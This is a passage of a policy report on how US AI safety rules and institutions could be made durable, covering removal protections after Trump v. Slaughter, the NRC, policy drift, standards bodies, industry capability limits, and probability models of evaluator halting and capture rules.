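| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, up to 2007 | 25% survived | Small group from an unusual period |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 federal programmes, 1971–2003 | About 15% ended within 20 years | Spending programmes differ from safety rules |
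| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws passed by Congress | Diverse coalitions' laws were less durable | An amendment can strengthen a law |

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Measures with broad support are more likely to pass many veto points and to survive afterwards. A researcher who compares survival rates may therefore credit veto points for durability that came from broad support.

Suppose politicians propose 100 popular measures and 100 unpopular ones. Each veto player approves 90% of the popular measures and 50% of the unpopular ones, independently of the others. Once adopted, 80% of popular measures and 40% of unpopular ones last ten years, however many veto players had to approve them.

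| | One veto player | Three veto players |
|---|---|---|
| Popular measures adopted | 90 | 73 |
| Unpopular measures adopted | 50 | 12 or 13 |
| Share of adopted measures that last | 66% | 74% |
| Number that last | 92 | 63 |

In this example, measures that passed three veto players look more durable because the veto players had already blocked more of the unpopular ones, not because they protected the measures that passed. The veto players also blocked many popular measures, so fewer measures survived overall.

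Researchers can reduce this problem but not remove it. Lewis took account of political conditions when each agency began, and Boin and colleagues chose agencies that began under similar conditions. Neither could measure exactly how much support each agency had. Maltzman and Shipan's result is harder to explain by popularity, which should have made the laws of diverse coalitions look more durable, not less.

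### Independent commissions and the power to remove their members

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by setting up an independent commission. The usual design has four parts:

- several members, often five, who decide by majority vote
- fixed terms that end in different years, so a new president cannot replace everyone at once
- a limit on how many members can belong to the same party
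- removal only "for cause", such as neglect of duty or misconduct

Even with these protections, presidents can gain control of an agency through ordinary appointments. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that presidents took about two years on average to win control of the National Labor Relations Board.

Independence also has drawbacks. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, call independent agencies the "orphans" of an overburdened government. They recommend moving the smaller ones into the executive branch, where they would benefit from the Justice Department's lawyers and the White House budget office's review. They do not recommend moving the major ones, because the move might not make them work better and could have unintended effects.

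The Supreme Court has changed its position on how far Congress can protect commissioners from removal by the president. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it struck down a law that required the Senate's consent for a president to remove a postmaster. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because it regarded their work as closer to that of a court or legislature than to that of the executive branch.

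In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director at will, but it left an exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power. For the next six years, an agency with several heads therefore had a better legal claim to independence than an agency with one.

In March 2025 Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter was told only that staying on would be "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

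The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in federal court. Congress could hardly create a federal AI regulator without giving it at least one of these powers, so the president could probably remove its members at will.

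The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Federal Reserve ruling, issued the same day, as narrow because the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

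The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can fairly blame a president for a regulator's mistakes only if the president controls the regulator. But Congress had given many commissions their powers on the understanding that they would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto an attempt to take those powers back. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto, even though it might never have granted the powers if it had known the president would control them.

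AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* points out that limits on removing an agency's leaders are only one part of its independence. Congress can still set the agency's duties in detail, require Senate confirmation of its leaders and let companies appeal to the courts. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for a commission to act. A supermajority rule could give the minority party a veto on a commission with members from both parties. These rules may stop a commission from weakening a regulation, but they can't make it take action, such as inspecting a laboratory.

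*Slaughter* is about the federal president's powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting the members of its own AI commission.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors, has all four features of an independent commission. Congress created it in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. A single agency had previously done both. The NRC's five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and no more than three can belong to one party. The statute allows members to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president chooses one of the members as chair.

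On 13 June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson, a Democrat, had chaired the commission under Biden, and his term ran until 2029. He said he was removed without cause. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans, so his removal left it evenly split.

Trump had already brought the commission's rules under closer control in February 2025, when he ordered independent regulators to send proposed rules to the White House budget office for review, as Democracy's *A Test of Executive Power* describes. The order also made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff.

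In May, a further presidential order dealt specifically with the NRC, which was supposed to set its own safety rules. The order told the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards and rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by late November 2026.

Having several members kept the NRC able to function after Hanson left, because it still had the three it needs for a quorum. An agency with a single head would have lost its only leader. But the remaining members could not reinstate Hanson, and they had reason to fear losing their own jobs if they resisted. The quorum rule is also a weakness, because a president could stop the commission from making decisions by removing three members.

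Under the test from the first section, the arrangement failed to protect Hanson's position, because Trump's decision settled the matter and no other body reversed it. After *Slaughter*, a court is unlikely to reverse it.

It is less clear whether the commission's safety work suffered. Trump complained in his May order that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Excessive caution also does harm if it keeps coal and gas plants running. Congress had also pressed for faster licensing in a 2024 law that passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, so the commission would probably have relaxed some of its procedures anyway.

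Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence of safety. A better test would be whether NRC commissioners have rejected a White House proposal on safety grounds and kept their jobs. Inspection results and formal objections from the agency's engineers could also reveal a problem before an accident happened.

The NRC had half a century of practice, a large technical staff and a detailed statute. The federal AI testing centre, which lost two directors within months, has had none of these. If the NRC's design could not protect a commissioner, it would probably not protect the members of a new federal AI commission any better.

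### Policy drift

A law can also fail without anyone repealing it or removing the officials who enforce it. Political scientists use the term policy drift when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect.

A US law from 1986 lets investigators obtain messages without a warrant once the emails have been stored for more than 180 days. When Congress wrote it, people usually downloaded their email, so old messages left on a company's server looked abandoned. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and large email companies now insist on one. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to add that requirement to the law, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The courts and companies have therefore fixed much of a problem that Congress left in the law.

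AI laws that rely on computing thresholds could drift quickly, covering less even if nobody weakens them. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's. An equally dangerous model would then fall outside the main duties of both laws unless another test covered it.

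Veto players may then prevent a repair. In the earlier line model, players with ideal points at 2, 6 and 9 agreed on a law with a strictness of 3. If new technology reduces its practical strictness to 1, all three would accept a repair that brought it almost back to 3. But if an election has replaced the player at 2 with someone at 0, the newcomer will block any repair. The newcomer could not have repealed the law, but blocking the repair preserves two-thirds of the reduction in strictness that a repeal would have achieved.

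Drift can also make a rule too strict. The NRC wrote many of its licensing rules for large water-cooled reactors, and in 2019 Congress gave it until the end of 2027 to write rules better suited to newer designs. A safety test written for today's AI models could likewise become a costly formality for later models that work differently.

Boin and colleagues concluded from the New Deal agencies that designers should aim for "adaptation" rather than survival. For AI laws, this usually means letting officials update technical details without a new statute. That power helps a law keep up with the technology only if officials can make the rules stricter as well as looser. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size thresholds but not lower them, so as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could gradually fall below the thresholds and no longer be covered.

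## Which designs could make safety commitments last without blocking them?

Officials need some freedom to update AI rules, but they can use the same freedom to weaken them. Most proposals for making safety measures last face a similar tradeoff. They take a decision away from one person, but the new arrangement is usually slower or more expensive, and it may be less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

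### A statute in place of an order

The most direct change would be for Congress to put into statute what presidents have done by order. A later president would then need Congress to repeal the measure, whereas Trump could cancel Biden's order alone. The House bill on the federal testing centre would give one agency this protection. Passing a statute takes longer than issuing an order, and often requires concessions to legislators who would prefer no measure at all.

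A statute protects only the tasks it spells out. If Congress established the testing centre and merely listed its purposes, the Commerce Secretary could still stop it from publishing anything. A more durable statute would require the centre to test every model above a certain capability level, publish a summary by a fixed date, and give Congress written reasons for withholding a result. An official who ignored these duties would be breaking the law.

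Congress can also create a new single decision-maker by statute. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. From its first day, the agency would have the power to block a model's release. Abolishing it would take joint consent. But if the agency had one head, that person could probably clear a dangerous model alone, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss a head who refused to.

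### A federal minimum that states may exceed

Under a federal minimum, Congress sets duties that apply everywhere, and states may add to them. The minimum wage works this way. Congress left the federal rate at $7.25 an hour from 2009 until at least 2025, but by then about thirty states had set higher rates. A federal minimum for AI safety would keep state rules as a backup, and the federal duties would still protect residents of a state whose governor vetoed a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the sponsors of the two House plans of November 2026 favour this approach.

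If a federal law leaves state laws in place, companies will still face different rules in different states. A federal law appeals to many companies mainly because it would replace the state ones, so a bill that doesn't may lose their support and fail.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress compromised on car emissions by letting only California set its own standards for new vehicles. Other states may copy them, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. But California needs a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which withdrew one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025, Congress and the president cancelled three waivers. A similar scheme for AI would last longer if California did not need permission.

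### Independent verification of safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but largely leaves them to judge whether they have done so. Under independent verification, outside experts check compliance instead. The idea predates the current bills. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups to give independent auditors full access to companies' systems and data and make their audits public.

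Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will voluntarily embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor figures such as the share of the company's AI research done by AI.

Giving outside evaluators access could help when warning signs never reach the people with the power to stop a test, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. It works best if the evaluators can report to a regulator or a board committee without going through management. Using several organisations also helps because one may notice or report what another doesn't, but it helps less if the company chooses all of them. Outside access takes money and staff time, and it weakens security somewhat because an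 attacker could steal the credentials of anyone who has it.

Verifiers can hold a company to its safety framework but cannot stop the company from rewriting it. In October 2023, OpenAI described an approach to catastrophic risk that relied partly on a deployment safety board shared with Microsoft and on a team working on the control of superintelligence. Narayanan and colleagues noted that by November 2025 the team had disbanded and some other provisions no longer applied. An auditor checking OpenAI against its current policy would not count either change as a violation. Verification therefore needs a legal minimum to check against, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want federal regulations to set.

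### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

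In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. At first, developers could choose to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

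The body would define frontier models by their scores on tests, which it might update every quarter. The rules would then still cover a model that became dangerous with little computing power, making them less prone to policy drift than rules with a fixed computing threshold. A board could also make these updates without waiting for Congress.

The proposal attracted unusually wide support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists among its backers Microsoft's Satya Nadella and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed licensing. Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body of this kind under the SEC.

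FINRA's record is less encouraging. A former head of enforcement said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits found that it had not used the label in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it, according to Kahn. The risk of capture may be greater for an AI body, because it would oversee far fewer companies and get most of its budget from a handful of them.

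Yoshua Bengio criticised the voluntary start of Hassabis's proposal and asked for a precise path to mandatory rules. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, so companies could delay the mandatory stage for years by disputing them. Congress could prevent this by setting a date when the tests become mandatory unless it votes for a delay. Developers who wanted more time would then need both chambers to agree.

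FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule, so an AI body modeled on FINRA would need the SEC's approval to tighten a safety test as well as to relax one.

### Shared limits among companies

A company that wants to pause may not do so if it expects its rivals to continue. To address this problem, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

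They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower numbers are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, when the model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

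Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could keep its score just short of the limit and make the model far more capable in the second stage.

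Altman and Brockman left the hardest parts open. Constantin points out that they proposed no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. In a short commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal. Anthropic's quick publication of its own data was a concrete result, though no company has bound itself to anything so far.

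Research on promises between governments suggests why publicity may not be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means making a promise more damaging to break, for example by announcing it publicly. Patell and Guest warn of the familiar risk that the people who made the promise leave or change their minds, and also that the gain from breaking it may grow enormously as AI improves. Bad publicity would matter little to a developer that expected to overtake everyone else by passing the limit first.

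Antitrust law is a further obstacle in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back their best products looks like such an agreement. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, because it did not accept that the dangers of competition itself could justify the ban. Agreements on technical safety standards are usually easier to defend, so companies would run less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing on how capable a model may be.

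There are three ways around the problem, and each changes who is in control:

- Each company could adopt the limits by itself, as Kaplan describes the proposal. This is legally safer, but each could also drop them by itself.
- The government could sponsor the agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, but an official could then end the arrangement by withdrawing approval.
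- Congress could impose the limits by statute or exempt the agreement from antitrust law. That would be the most durable solution and the slowest.

### A power to veto uses of research

Someone who helps to build an AI system usually has no say in what others later do with it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a formal veto over the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law. A committee, rather than one researcher, would hold this veto. It would include people from the affected communities, with the same voting power as the technical experts. Developers could appeal, and rules against retaliation would protect anyone who used the veto.

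Universities could write the power into contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants, so no new treaty would be necessary. The proposal addresses cases where everybody knows about a risk but nobody has both the authority and the duty to act.

The paper includes a simple model of that failure, in which n actors share responsibility equally and must also coordinate. The fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n, or about 0.13 with six actors. The model sets this fraction to 1 whenever a binding veto exists, so it illustrates the argument but cannot test it, since a real committee might be timid, badly informed or divided.

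Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile actors could capture a veto committee. The veto would also cover transfer and deployment but not publication, and a committee can do little about a method anyone can read or a model anyone can download. The veto would block some uses many people support, such as defending a country under attack, and voters may reasonably ask why a university committee should make that decision.

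American universities already give a committee this sort of power over experiments on people. Federal rules require a review board to approve most such research. University officials can stop a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected.

### Rules for halting a model

Many of these designs let people stop a model, so their results depend on how many people must agree to stop it. Suppose three evaluators test each model independently. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model.

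- If any one of them can halt the model, a dangerous one gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. The rule therefore stops 99% of dangerous models. It also stops 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of safe ones.
- If at least two must agree, they stop a dangerous model with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.90, and a safe one with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.03.
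- If all three must agree, the probabilities are 0.8³ = 0.51 and 0.1³ = 0.001.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, requiring two evaluators to agree on a halt prevents about 23 mistaken halts but releases about 0.5 more dangerous models than letting any one evaluator halt. Letting any one halt is better if a dangerous release does more than about 48 times as much harm as a mistaken halt. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could help to start an epidemic, but not for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

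A mistaken halt does much less harm if it is short, which is the reason for letting one evaluator halt a model but requiring several to agree to resume. Suppose all three evaluators run new tests after a halt, and their errors are independent of those in the first round. If two must agree to resume, the probability that a model is halted and stays halted is 0.992 × 0.896 = 0.89 for a dangerous model and 0.271 × 0.028 = 0.008 for a safe one. If all three must agree, the figures are 0.992 × 0.992 = 0.98 and 0.271 × 0.271 = 0.07.

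| Rule | Dangerous models stopped for good | Safe models stopped for good |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can halt, with no second round | 99% | 27% |
| Two must agree to halt | 90% | 3% |
| All three must agree to halt | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any one can halt, two must agree to resume | 89% | 0.8% |
| Any one can halt, all three must agree to resume | 98% | 7% |

The last rule catches almost as many dangerous models as the first and permanently blocks about a quarter as many safe ones. But it would still delay 27% of safe models while the evaluators repeated their tests.

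The improvement comes entirely from the new evidence. If the three evaluators repeat their first opinions, requiring two votes to resume gives the same final results as requiring two votes to halt, and requiring all three votes to resume gives the same results as letting any one evaluator halt for good. A halting rule should therefore specify what new testing must happen and by when. It should also require new evidence for a second halt, or one stubborn evaluator could stop the same model repeatedly.

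### Capture

The number of people who must agree also affects how much damage a captured evaluator can do. A developer might win over one of the three, who then never objects, or a rival might win over one, who then always objects.

| Who must agree to halt | Dangerous models stopped if one evaluator never objects | Safe models stopped if one evaluator always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 96% | 100% |
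| Two | 64% | 19% |
| All three | 0% | 1% |

If any one of the three evaluators can halt a release, a developer must win over all three to be sure of releasing. If all three must agree to a halt, the developer needs to win over only one. Requiring two is a compromise, because one captured evaluator can then neither prevent nor impose a halt alone. Different bodies could appoint the evaluators so that no company or official influences all of them, and a compulsory levy could replace fees that a company might threaten to withdraw.

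### Who gets the job

A company could also give a veto to one safety officer. But managers who know that the post carries a veto may fill it with someone less independent, less cautious or less likely to notice a problem than the person they would otherwise choose. Comparing the same officer with and without the veto would miss any such effect.

Suppose an independent adviser without a veto notices 80% of serious dangers and persuades the managers to act on 70% of those. The adviser then stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the dangers. A more compliant officer who vetoes every danger they notice, but notices only half, stops 50%, so the veto has made the company slightly less safe.

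This objection is weaker if someone other than the managers appoints the officer, as Anthropic's trust does for some directors. Companies would still have a reason to lobby whoever chooses. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would help an independent officer stay independent, but they would also protect a compliant one. Another option is to keep a strong adviser inside the company and give the veto to an outside body that hears from the adviser directly.

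### Speed and accountability

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for giving power to one person in *Federalist* No. 70, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He argued that a single executive could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", and that these qualities diminish as more people are put in charge. Several executives might also disagree during an emergency.

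He also argued that having more than one executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others or claim to have been overruled. The public then does not know whom to punish or remove. Sahoo and colleagues have the same worry about AI research, where a long chain of funders, universities and contractors lets everyone disclaim responsibility, but their remedy is a committee.

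Hamilton did not apply this reasoning to lawmaking, because he thought quick decisions in a legislature were more often harmful than helpful and disagreement there encouraged careful thought. On that view, many people should agree on the rules for AI and one official should carry them out.

A rule that lets one person halt a model and requires several to resume it addresses much of the concern about speed, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping can sometimes cause harm. When Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that used the model to defend software also lost access. An emergency power to halt a model may therefore need exceptions for defenders from the start.

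Named votes can partly address the argument about blame. If each evaluator must publish a signed decision with reasons, the public can see who missed a danger, even when the group decided together. If security requires some secrecy, the evaluators could give the full reasons to a legislative committee and publish a summary. A single official is not automatically accountable. Lutnick decided alone on the June restriction, but the public has never seen his evidence.

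### Review dates and expiry clauses

Any design that makes a good rule last will also protect a bad one. Legislators who are unsure whether a rule is right can add a review date, which requires officials to re-examine the rule but leaves it in force, or an expiry clause, which ends the rule unless the legislature renews it.

Requiring joint consent protects a law from repeal, but if the law has an expiry clause, the same requirement makes it harder to keep. In the earlier line model, the newcomer who wanted no rules could not repeal the law alone, but could end a law with an expiry date by refusing to renew it. Similarly, the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

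Expiry clauses are therefore better suited to powers that officials might abuse or keep for too long, such as an emergency power to shut down models or a federal ban on state rules. US national emergencies show what can happen without one. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, so to end an emergency Congress now has to pass a law that the president can veto. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

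For a duty that protects the public, such as reporting incidents, a review date is usually safer. But legislators can ignore a review. Congress dealt with a similar problem when it had to close military bases, because almost every member wanted to keep the ones in their own district. In four rounds between 1991 and 2005, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. Once the president had approved the whole list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution to reject it. An expert body could update AI tests and thresholds in the same way, so that opponents could block an update only by winning a vote.

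Legislators could also write some updates into the law in advance. For example, a computing threshold might fall by half each year unless officials published reasons for keeping it unchanged. If training became more efficient at the same rate, the law would keep covering equally capable models without anyone having to act. The threshold would begin to cover harmless models if efficiency improved more slowly, and officials would then have to intervene to stop it from falling.
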